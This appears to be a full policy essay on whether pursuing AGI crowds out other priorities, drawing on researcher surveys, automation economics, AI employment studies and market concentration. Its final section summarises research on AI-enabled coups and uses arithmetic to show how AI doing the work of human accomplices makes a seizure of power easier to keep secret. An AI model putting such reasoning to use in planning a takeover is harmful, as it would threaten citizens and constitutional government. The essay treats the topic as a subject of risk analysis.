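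Supporters of AGI could concede most of this and still defend the goal, because a general system can serve many purposes. Suppose a separate AI system costs $5 million for each task, and only 50 tasks have buyers who can pay that much. Those buyers would spend $250 million on 50 systems, and the other tasks would have none. Now suppose a general model costs $200 million to train and $100,000 to adapt to each task. The same buyers could cover their 50 tasks for $205 million, and anyone else could then add a task for $100,000. The gain is greatest for people who could not pay for a separate system, such as patients with a rare disease or speakers of a small language.

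Assistive technology, which Mitchell sees AGI pushing aside, might benefit from general models. The makers of an app that describes a street to a blind pedestrian could build it more cheaply on a general model that somebody else paid for. They would still have to check whether the model's mistakes put blind people in danger, which might not be any cheaper, and Mitchell says this kind of careful analysis gets neglected.

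This argument supports broad systems more than AGI. A model can be useful for thousands of tasks without matching people at nearly all of them, and a company could aim for breadth without making human ability its target.

Sceptics used to have the stronger case on whether broad systems can also be deep. AI's best-known scientific successes came from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Respondents to a 2025 survey of AI researchers pointed to AlphaFold as a model of how AI can speed up science, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

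In 2026 general-purpose models produced results of at least comparable difficulty. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. As Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the result means no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a large table of numbers.

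These proofs make it hard to argue that a general model must be mediocre at everything. They are less informative about whether general models can reach the same depth in other subjects. Belova and colleagues, who favour specialised models, had written in March 2026 that large language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, where people have already worked out rigorous concepts and rules. The two proofs are consistent with that view, though equally impressive results in medicine or law would count against it.

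### Would AGI solve the other problems?

A bolder defence is that AGI would solve the neglected problems itself, so money spent on AGI now is also money spent on them. Masayoshi Son, for example, promised at the Stargate launch that superintelligence would solve problems people had never thought they could solve. Salvaggio replies that this makes society dependent on advances that may never come. Salvaggio also responds to the related claim that AGI inspires scientists to be ambitious, saying that the world already has plenty of ambitious problems to apply computing to.

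A simple calculation shows what the defence has to assume. Suppose that a research programme started today would end some social harm in 10 years, and that there is only enough money for either the programme or AGI. If the money goes to AGI, there is a probability p that AGI ends the harm after 5 years. If it doesn't, the programme starts then and finishes in year 15. The expected wait is

5p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 10p years,

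which is shorter than 10 years only if p is greater than one half. For AGI to end the harm, it has to arrive within the 5 years, it has to find a solution, and people with power have to carry the solution out. If the chance of each of the first two is 80 percent and the chance of the third is 50 percent, p is 0.32 and the expected wait is 11.8 years. Even if AGI were certain to arrive and certain to find an answer, the 50 percent chance of anyone acting on it would make waiting no better than starting the programme now.

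The proofs of 2026 are a reason to think AI is more likely to answer hard technical questions. Salvaggio's article began with reasons to doubt that AGI was close, and those reasons are now less convincing. For social priorities, though, the probability that people will act is often the lowest of the three, and proving theorems does not raise it.

Discrimination in hiring is a good example. Researchers already know how to detect it, and many countries have made it illegal. The obstacles are more likely to be employers who will not open their records, regulators with too few staff and governments with other priorities. An AI system could analyse those records quickly, but only if somebody made the employer hand them over. Disputes over how to share the gains from automation are harder still, because shareholders and dismissed workers have conflicting interests, and a computer cannot check whether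 a division of the profits is right in the way it can check a proof.

Some priorities have a large technical component. Cheaper batteries would help with climate change whatever governments did, and better methods for seeing why a model rejected a loan application would help regulators who already want to act. The promise that AGI will help is much more credible for these priorities, but it would be a poor reason to postpone work on problems where people already know what to do and have not done it.

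### What AI researchers want

Critics of AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey appeared in a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53 percent were in North America.

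In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that 77 percent of respondents prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23 percent preferred "the direct pursuit of AGI". Salvaggio takes this as a sign that most experts think AGI distracts from better goals.

The question's wording does not support a conclusion that strong. Hardly anyone would choose an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and a person who works on AGI could sincerely want both AGI and an acceptable balance. Asking researchers to divide a budget between AGI and named alternatives would have revealed more about their priorities. The number of people represented by the 77 percent is also uncertain, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent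 answered those on robots and other physical systems. If the AGI questions were as popular as the ones on reasoning, the 77 percent would amount to about 200 people.

Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents were wary of AGI but did not reject it. The Decoder reports that 70 percent opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, while 82 percent thought AGI built by private companies should be under public control. About 76 percent thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A lack of resources for AI ethics research concerned 58 percent. This finding is closer to the complaint about crowding out than the 77 percent figure is, but it does not attribute the shortage to AGI.

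Researchers were also divided before the AAAI survey. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of language-processing researchers, found that 58 percent thought AGI should be an important concern for their field. About 23 percent expected AI to bring revolutionary change but did not think AGI was important, so researchers can take AI's large effects seriously without adopting AGI as a goal.

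O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 51 percent thought AGI was inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. Among those who did not think it inevitable, 10 percent named hype as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 2 percent of those who did. Respondents clearly favoured government funding for AI research in healthcare and education, and were much less keen on funding military uses. Fewer than one in twelve of the people invited completed the survey, so its results may overrepresent researchers with strong views.

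Researchers' views may have changed since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. This result is not directly comparable with the 70 percent who had opposed a halt, because the two surveys asked different questions of different people. A researcher could oppose halting all research and still support slowing the most advanced projects. The AAAI respondents also answered before the proofs of 2026 and before anyone at OpenAI had announced that AGI was here, so their doubts about scaling are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

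### Other goals for the field

Some researchers reject AGI as a research goal for reasons that have little to do with its social effects. Goldfeder and colleagues think that a goal for the field should be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that each of the leading definitions of AGI fails at least one of these tests. They consider universal ability unachievable, because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem. They consider definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because humans are not general either. For example, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, and an ordinary computer program can beat him. They say that nobody can properly test whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, because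 the list of tasks to test would keep growing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to the claim that humans are not general. They say a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. These claims can both be true, because the first assumes unlimited resources. The theorem does not settle whether humans are general, because it covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern to learn. A system could do badly on those and still be excellent at everything people care about.

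Their replacement is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to outperform humans at any important human task and can also take on useful tasks that humans cannot do. Progress could be measured by how quickly a system learns something new. This is clearer than most definitions of AGI, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could fairly object that the new goal presumes value-neutrality as much as the old one.

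Belova and colleagues propose a network of small expert models. To evaluate a new drug, a coordinating model would send the legal questions to one expert and the biochemistry to another, and the experts would then reconcile their answers. An organisation could replace one expert without retraining the rest. Belova and colleagues expect such a network to approach the breadth of AGI as it adds experts, so they object more to the single giant model than to AGI itself. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, likewise treats self-configuring systems as a stage on the way to AGI.

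These proposals set aside nothing for research on AI's social effects, but smaller and cheaper models could help indirectly by letting more universities take part. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, raised a different objection in IBM's *Beyond big models*, saying that if AGI implies replacement, "AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it". Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence does not answer that objection, because a payroll clerk would see little difference between a system that outperforms people at most paid work and one that can quickly learn to outperform them at any task that matters.

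## Automation: whether aiming at human abilities favours replacing workers

Economics has a fuller version of Francesca Rossi's objection that AI should augment people instead of replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, argues that researchers who try to match human abilities will mostly build substitutes for workers, who will then have too little power to change the direction of the technology. If he is right, the pursuit of human-level AI crowds out engineering that would give people abilities they have never had.

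### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) uses the term "human-like" instead of "human-level" AI because Brynjolfsson does not think intelligence falls on a single scale. A pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than any person, and a chimpanzee has a better short-term memory. His argument still applies to most definitions of AGI, and most directly to OpenAI's, because that definition is based on paid work.

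The argument depends on the difference between automation and augmentation. In automation, a machine does a task that a worker already does, so the employer can choose between them. The employer needs both in augmentation, because the machine enables the worker to do something new. In Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation, an entrepreneur will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. But a machine that matches a person at a task is almost by definition a substitute for that person.

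An employer who has a cheap substitute for workers can offer them less. Workers also lose control over knowledge. No employer can own what an experienced mechanic knows about engines, so the employer has to pay the mechanic for it and listen to them. Once software contains the same knowledge, a company can own it, copy it and sell it. Brynjolfsson expects economic and then political power to concentrate as this happens.

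By this stage workers can do little to reverse the process. A fully automated economy could be very rich and share its income widely, but people whose work nobody needed would have nothing to withhold if the owners later decided to share less. They would also have little say in what kind of AI came next. Brynjolfsson compares this to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners should compensate the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and went back on the bargain.

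He also thinks that matching human abilities is an unambitious way to create wealth. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated all the work of their day, including herding sheep, making pots, repairing carts and bleeding the sick, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure. But their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours, because most of the value created since has come from goods and services that did not exist then.

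Human-like machines do not necessarily eliminate jobs. Brynjolfsson himself points out that software might read mammograms better than a radiologist and still leave the radiologist 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. In earlier work, he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. A machine that replaces a person at one task can therefore make the same person more productive at the rest of the job. But this protects workers only while AI falls short of human level. A system that met OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence could do most of the remaining paid tasks too.

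### How the same gain can create or destroy work

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. On this view, new technology can change the demand for labour in three ways. It can take over some of the tasks (the displacement effect). It can make the product cheaper, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). It can also create new tasks (the new-task effect).

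If an accounting firm prepares 1,000 sets of accounts a year, spending 10 staff hours on each, and buys software that replaces 4 of those hours, its output per hour on this work rises by two-thirds. But the total number of staff hours the firm needs depends on its customers and on what else its staff can do.

| What happens after the firm buys the software | Sets of accounts | Hours of work on each | Total hours |
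|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Sales stay the same | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 |
| Sales rise by 20 percent | 1,200 | 6 | 7,200 |
| Sales double | 2,000 | 6 | 12,000 |
| Sales rise by 20 percent, and staff spend 3 hours giving each client new advice | 1,200 | 9 | 10,800 |

Without new tasks, the firm needs more labour only if sales rise by more than two-thirds. If labour is its only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 40 percent, so a rise in sales that large means customers spend more in total than before. Such a rise is plausible for something people wanted but could not afford. Brynjolfsson gives the example of jet engines, which made each pilot far more productive and increased demand for flights so much that the number of pilots grew. It is less plausible for annual accounts, because most businesses need only one set a year however cheap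 they are.

Total hours also don't measure pay. If the software took over the four hardest hours of work and left six that anyone could learn to do in a week, the firm could double its staff while qualified accountants lost most of their income. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the net effect of AI on employment as still uncertain.

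### Choosing the direction of innovation

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, have long argued that societies can choose which of these effects new technology mostly has. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply this argument to AI in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable, and illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics.

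The Aviation Maintenance Automator tells an untrained person what to do at each step. Airlines save money, but they no longer have a reason to pay more for trained mechanics, so mechanics' pay falls even if airlines hire more of them. The AMT Assistant suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then deal with rarer faults. It helps most mechanics, though experienced ones may face more competition from beginners. AMT Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few experts to undercut.

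Acemoglu and his co-authors think only the creation of new tasks, as in the spacecraft example, is clearly good for workers. This is a stricter standard than augmentation usually implies. An electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster, but if the price of wiring falls more than the amount of wiring rises, electricians can earn less. New tasks have been very important in the past, since more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

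Acemoglu and colleagues think that incentives discourage companies from choosing such tools, even if the tools would benefit both firms and workers. Suppose skilled staff are hard to replace and therefore receive $6 million of the $10 million a firm produces, leaving $4 million for the owners. A machine that makes the staff replaceable might reduce output to $9 million but also reduce their share to $4 million. The owners would get $5 million, $1 million more than before, even though the firm produces less. Developers then build the machines such owners want, and become better at building those than other tools.

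Their final explanation is that computer scientists are "gripped by an ideological vision" that treats AGI, meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, as the field's highest pursuit. Firms that expect AGI within a few years may also see no point in designing tools for workers they expect to replace. Projects could then disappear because their sponsors stopped believing they would be useful for long, even if AGI research took no money or staff from them.

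The three economists consider nine policy directions, including investing in AI for health care and education, hiring AI experts into government, giving grants for worthwhile tools, enforcing competition law, giving workers a voice, protecting workers' expertise from firms that would copy it into software, and loosening occupational licences. They would also change the tax code. Brynjolfsson illustrates the problem with the current code by imagining two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The government may collect the same corporate tax from both, but only the first pays payroll taxes and has employees who pay income tax. In 2021 the top federal rate in the United States was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

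The economist Joshua Gans wants technology to make incomes more equal, but in *WTF is pro-worker AI* he objects to the idea of pro-worker AI, doubting that anyone knows what it is. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the free-market think tank AEI, adds that millions of business decisions, rather than a plan designed in Washington, shape a technology's effects.

Some of the examples from Acemoglu and his colleagues support this objection. The American patent office, for instance, has a search tool that suggests documents similar to those an examiner has already found relevant. They tentatively call it pro-worker, but only if examiners use the time they save for deeper comparisons. An official deciding whether to subsidise the tool could hardly know in advance whether examiners would do so. The objection is much weaker against the proposal to tax labour and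 capital more equally, because the government would not have to classify any tools. Brynjolfsson prefers broad tax incentives and training to specific mandates for this reason.

### Does the goal steer design, or do buyers?

Brynjolfsson says that technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all find automation too attractive, but only the technologists are drawn to it by the goal of matching human abilities. A professor who needs a project for a graduate student can pick something humans already do, which proves that it is possible and useful. Managers like automation because labour is almost every company's largest cost, and because putting a machine into an existing process is easier than redesigning the process. Managers and the tax rates set by legislators would favour automation even if no researcher had ever tried to build AGI.

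Narrow tools can replace workers too, as Amazon's warehouse automation may do. The same technology can also serve opposite purposes. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that helps cleaners with disabilities choose products and techniques, with Amazon Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They suspect the two are technically similar and differ in whether the people in charge wanted to support workers or control them. They cannot say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance.

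Interviews with business customers also suggest that buyers have a lot of influence. *Working with AI* (2026) draws on Anthropic's interviews with people at 58 companies that use its AI model, Claude. It reports that some companies automated work from the top down, while others let staff experiment or reorganised jobs around AI. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. All of these companies could buy the same models, so the models alone did not determine how each company used them. But every company was an Anthropic customer, so the interviews cannot show what employers would have done if developers had offered them different kinds of tools.

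### What people do with a general model

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Software sorts conversations into automation, where the user gives Claude a task with little or no further input, and augmentation, where the two work on it together. A request to translate a document is automation, and so is a request to edit an email followed by an instruction to make it more casual, because Claude still does the work. Asking Claude to explain a statistical method and then applying it yourself would be augmentation.

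In a sample of Claude conversations from November 2025, people augmented their work in 52 percent and automated it in 45 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Automation is more common when companies connect Claude directly to their own software. In September 2025 Anthropic found it in 77 percent of those business uses, compared with about half on its chat website. Some of this difference arises because nobody is present to work with Claude when, for example, a program sends it a thousand invoices overnight.

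Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares how much Claude decides for itself in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5, but does not give a new overall split. Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code, which can carry out long tasks, than in chat and Cowork, Claude Code's counterpart for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but one human prompt in Claude Code.

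Among conversations that used the same model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy, so its more frequent use of Anthropic's most capable models does not fully explain the gap. This is some of the best evidence on what steers automation, since it suggests that a product's design matters separately from the ability of the model inside it. Developers are still responsible, because Anthropic decided to build and sell Claude Code. People also choose which product to use, and those who want to delegate may prefer Claude Code.

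These data describe conversations, not jobs. A freelance translator who hands whole documents to Claude may take on more clients and keep all the extra income, although every conversation counts as automation. A manager who works with Claude on a report counts as augmenting, even if the company would otherwise have hired an analyst. The Index also leaves out people who use other companies' models and work done without AI.

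In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, the people who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. But the sample was unrepresentative. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women. Over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had more than a 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year. People who delegate work to AI may be right to feel secure while the colleagues who used to do that work are at risk.

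Anthropic's workforce shows how one system can augment some people and replace others. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, while junior technical positions became a smaller share of the company's hiring. Managers now look more for autonomy and judgement than for technical expertise. Human attention has become the main limit on what agents achieve, since even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

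### Employment since ChatGPT

If AI mainly substitutes for people, employment figures should eventually show it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, using records from the American payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a time. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

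They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations therefore fell by 19 percent relative to the less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

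The study also supports the Turing Trap's central distinction. Using Anthropic's labels, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it to complement their work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. One possible reason is that AI is good at what can be learned from textbooks and written procedures, which is what new graduates have to offer, and worse at what comes from years of practice.

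Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for an earlier version of these results. Companies may stop hiring when borrowing becomes expensive, regardless of AI. But interest rates now seem unlikely to explain most of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked and remains after controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Education is a more serious complication. The gap is smaller between occupations with similar levels of education, either because graduates had other problems or because AI affects graduates most. It is also smaller in national surveys, and some differences between the occupations existed before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

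Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that in France, too, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with many tasks. The study covered over 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer people were leaving permanent jobs, though, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

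Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more difficulty finding jobs in highly exposed occupations, while workers in exposed and less exposed occupations left or lost their jobs at about the same rate. Because the Bank measured the change from 2019, some of it may have come before ChatGPT.

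Evidence from Norway challenges the claim that AI is already pushing young people out of work. In 2025, 35 percent of Norwegian workers used generative AI in their jobs, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. If using AI at work were enough to reduce junior hiring, Norway should have been among the first places where this happened. But researchers there used three methods to compare young people in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and found no evidence that AI made young people particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

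Reduced hiring fits the Turing Trap even though few people have been dismissed. Hollywood screenwriters accepted word processors but resisted AI with a long strike in 2023, which they could do because studios still needed them. Graduates who are never hired have no employer to strike against and no union to join. However, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a change in employment but not in base pay, so there is little sign yet that AI has forced down the wages of people who have jobs.

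None of these studies shows that the goal of AGI caused the effects they measured, because they compare people who are more exposed to today's AI with people who are less exposed. Testing whether the goal mattered would require comparing today's AI with the tools companies would have built if they had aimed at something else, and payroll data can't show what those tools would have been.

### Has research on automation shrunk or grown?

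Research that measures the effects of AI on work appears to be growing quickly, so it is hard to argue that economists have abandoned the subject for AGI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite about two dozen other studies from 2025 and 2026 on similar questions, and their laboratory now updates its main results every month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation. The research is still at an early stage, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes.

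The race to build AGI has probably increased research on automation. It produced the tools whose effects economists want to measure, made the question urgent for governments, and generated new usage records. Automation research also loses few people to AGI laboratories, because labour economists do most of it. Those economists might otherwise have studied something equally important, such as the effect of housing costs on wages, but that would be a loss to other areas of economics.

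The pursuit of AGI is more likely to crowd out engineering for augmentation, since both need the same programmers and computing power. Brynjolfsson says that the goal of human-level AI attracted "many of the best and brightest minds" to replacing human labour instead of assisting it. Acemoglu and his co-authors agree that most effort goes into automation and AGI, but they acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal and that no authoritative estimates exist. General models also help augmentation. The cleaners' assistant, for example, runs on a large language model. Comparing how many new workplace tools took over existing tasks with how many created new ones would be a better test of crowding out than counting economics papers.

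AI companies now do considerable research on jobs. According to Anthropic's *Economics*, its team publishes studies and pays for outside ones. The team has built a model of the American economy in 2030 that treats jobs as bundles of tasks, some of which AI automates, augments or creates. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* reports that unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the rate of growth. If growth is faster than ever before, wages and job prospects worsen for knowledge workers, although society becomes far richer overall.

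Anthropic sells automation, so it has an interest in what such research finds. It has published some results that are awkward for it, including the decline in its own junior hiring. Still, it chooses which questions to ask and which data to release, and academic economists partly depend on those choices. Brynjolfsson's finding about automation and augmentation, for example, uses labels that Anthropic supplied. Some critics of the industry also have ties to it. David Autor, one of Acemoglu's co-authors, acknowledges support from a Google fellowship programme, though he has still criticised the pursuit of AGI. The greater risk is that outsiders cannot check a company's findings. Economists could test the interest-rate explanation because they had payroll records from another source, but nobody outside Anthropic can reclassify private conversations with Claude.

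## Concentration of power as a result of the goal and as a subject of research

Brynjolfsson worries that power could become concentrated once employers no longer need workers. AI companies might gain power long before that, because few organisations can afford to compete with them. Critics of AGI complain both that the goal concentrates power and that too few people study the problem. These complaints need separate evidence, because power can become more concentrated while research on it grows. For example, if two companies came to dominate the industry, lawyers and economists would probably publish more about it.

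### What people mean by concentration of power

People who write about AI use the phrase to mean market power, influence over research and policy, or political takeover.

A company has market power if it can raise its prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. If only two companies sold a model good enough to manage a hospital's records and both doubled their prices, the hospital would have to pay. Influence over research and policy is the ability to affect which questions researchers ask and which laws governments consider. A company might gain it by funding studies, or by being the only organisation able to explain a new model to a minister. In a political takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize control of a country unconstitutionally.

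Any of these can exist without the others. A company with a monopoly on dental-imaging software would have market power but no prospect of taking over a government. A general with sole control of a force of military drones could overthrow a government without having any market power. They can also reinforce each other, for instance when a company uses monopoly profits to lobby against competition law.

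### From AGI to a few large companies

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue in *Artificial Power* that the pursuit of AGI concentrates power. Their report comes from the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies. In their account, companies pursue AGI by training ever larger models, which require computing power, data and staff that few firms have. Those firms then say that AGI is close, which attracts the investment they need to keep growing and gives governments a reason to help them and delay regulating them. The chapter *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that could supposedly solve everything takes priority over every other solution.

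In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) put more weight on what the promise of AGI is used to excuse, calling claims of AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They also say that many people who focus on AGI want to abandon all other scientific and socially useful work, which is about the strongest possible claim of crowding out. Their evidence is mostly what executives and investors have said, such as Marc Andreessen's prediction that AI will "crash wages" and make consumer goods almost free. Such statements show what some powerful people want or expect, but not that any research has stopped.

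The history of large models makes it hard to attribute their scale to the goal of AGI. Brennan and colleagues date the turn to scale to around 2012, when it became clear that existing methods worked much better with more data and computing power. In that year's most famous result, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train a program for the narrow task of labelling photographs. OpenAI did not exist until 2015. Large technology companies bought more computers because the method worked and they already had the data and money it required. Scale is also profitable in ordinary businesses. The AI Now Institute points out that Meta invests heavily in AI for advertising, which it could do profitably even if nobody there cared about AGI.

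The goal of human-level AI does not require scale either. The Dartmouth researchers asked for ten men and two months, and Belova and colleagues expect a network of small models to approach the breadth of AGI.

The goal may still affect how far companies scale their models. Suppose a model trained for $1 million makes errors in 16 percent of cases, and each tenfold increase in spending halves the errors. A company selling transcription software might find 4 percent good enough and stop at $100 million, which many companies could raise. A company that wanted to match the best human experts might need 1 percent, which would cost $10 billion. Both companies benefit from scale because of the method they use, but only the more ambitious target costs more than most companies could raise. Competition could have the same effect without the goal of AGI, though, if customers always moved to the most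 accurate transcription software.

### Who can still train a leading model

In 2025 the AI Now Institute counted six main players in the market: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two years earlier, smaller companies such as Stability AI and Inflection AI had also looked like challengers. The list leaves out Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish capable models that others can download and adapt. It includes the newcomers OpenAI and Anthropic, which might never have raised so much money if investors had not believed in AGI. The goal of AGI may therefore have given the older technology giants their most serious rivals, although both newcomers have relied on those giants for money and computing power.

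Another newcomer would now need a very large amount of capital. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and a further $26 billion in a private sale. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in the company's October filing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion, or almost $200 million a day, due in the twelve months after September. Some of the money will pay for answering customers' requests, so an organisation that only wanted to train a leading model could spend much less, but it would still need far more than a university has.

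In 2012, two graphics cards were enough to lead the field. By 2024, a typical academic could use about four much more powerful ones, but these were nowhere near enough to keep up. Governments are trying to close the gap, but the computation needed to keep up is still growing. Britain plans to expand its shared AI supercomputers twentyfold by 2030, but if training computation keeps doubling every five months, it will grow that much in about 22 months.

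Academic researchers can fall behind AI companies without being crowded out. A professor with four chips can still run every experiment that was possible on them before Anthropic leased its computing capacity. The pursuit of AGI displaces the professor's work only if the companies' demand raises chip prices, if they hire away the professor's students, or if the interesting questions now concern models too large to run on four chips. This last problem is serious for researchers studying why a leading model behaves as it does, because finding out can require retraining the model with one thing changed.

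### Public money and light regulation

The promise of AGI may also help companies get favourable treatment from governments. AI Now Institute researchers say that the Biden and Trump administrations both tried to keep American companies ahead in the race to AGI through investment, executive authority and a reluctance to regulate. Hanna and Bender say that the promise of AGI also helped motivate the Stargate data-centre venture and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July, so it did not become law.

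Rivalry between countries could explain much of the support. The AI Now researchers recount that in the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. They present the programme, which failed on its own terms, as a warning about grand promises. But it also suggests that fear of a foreign competitor can bring in public money even when few people are talking about AGI. Comparing AI with another strategic industry, such as semiconductors, might show how much extra support the promise of AGI brings.

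The argument about private investment has held up less well. In 2025 the AI Now Institute described the industry as a bubble with no profitable uses in sight, which would make the promise of AGI essential to keeping investors interested. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Investors now have a reason to buy its shares besides the promise of AGI. But Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. An ambition very close to AGI is therefore still part of the company's pitch to investors.

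The AI Now researchers are more persuasive about influence over who counts as an expert. If a general system is about to transform medicine, the people who build it start to look like authorities on medicine, while nurses look like people who will only be affected by it. In their example from chemistry, a team announced that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, and two materials chemists then found systematic errors in the work. This shows why specialists should check AI results, but the team could have made those errors without believing in AGI.

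### Coups that need fewer people

People who expect AGI have produced much of the recent research on extreme concentration of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company might use very capable AI to take over a country.

Anyone who seizes power today needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. A coup in Moscow failed in August 1991 partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. AI could make coups much easier by doing the work of many of these people. Suppose each person a plot needs has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 500 people then has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance of staying secret, which is less than 1 percent. If AI did the work of 480 of them, the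 chance would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

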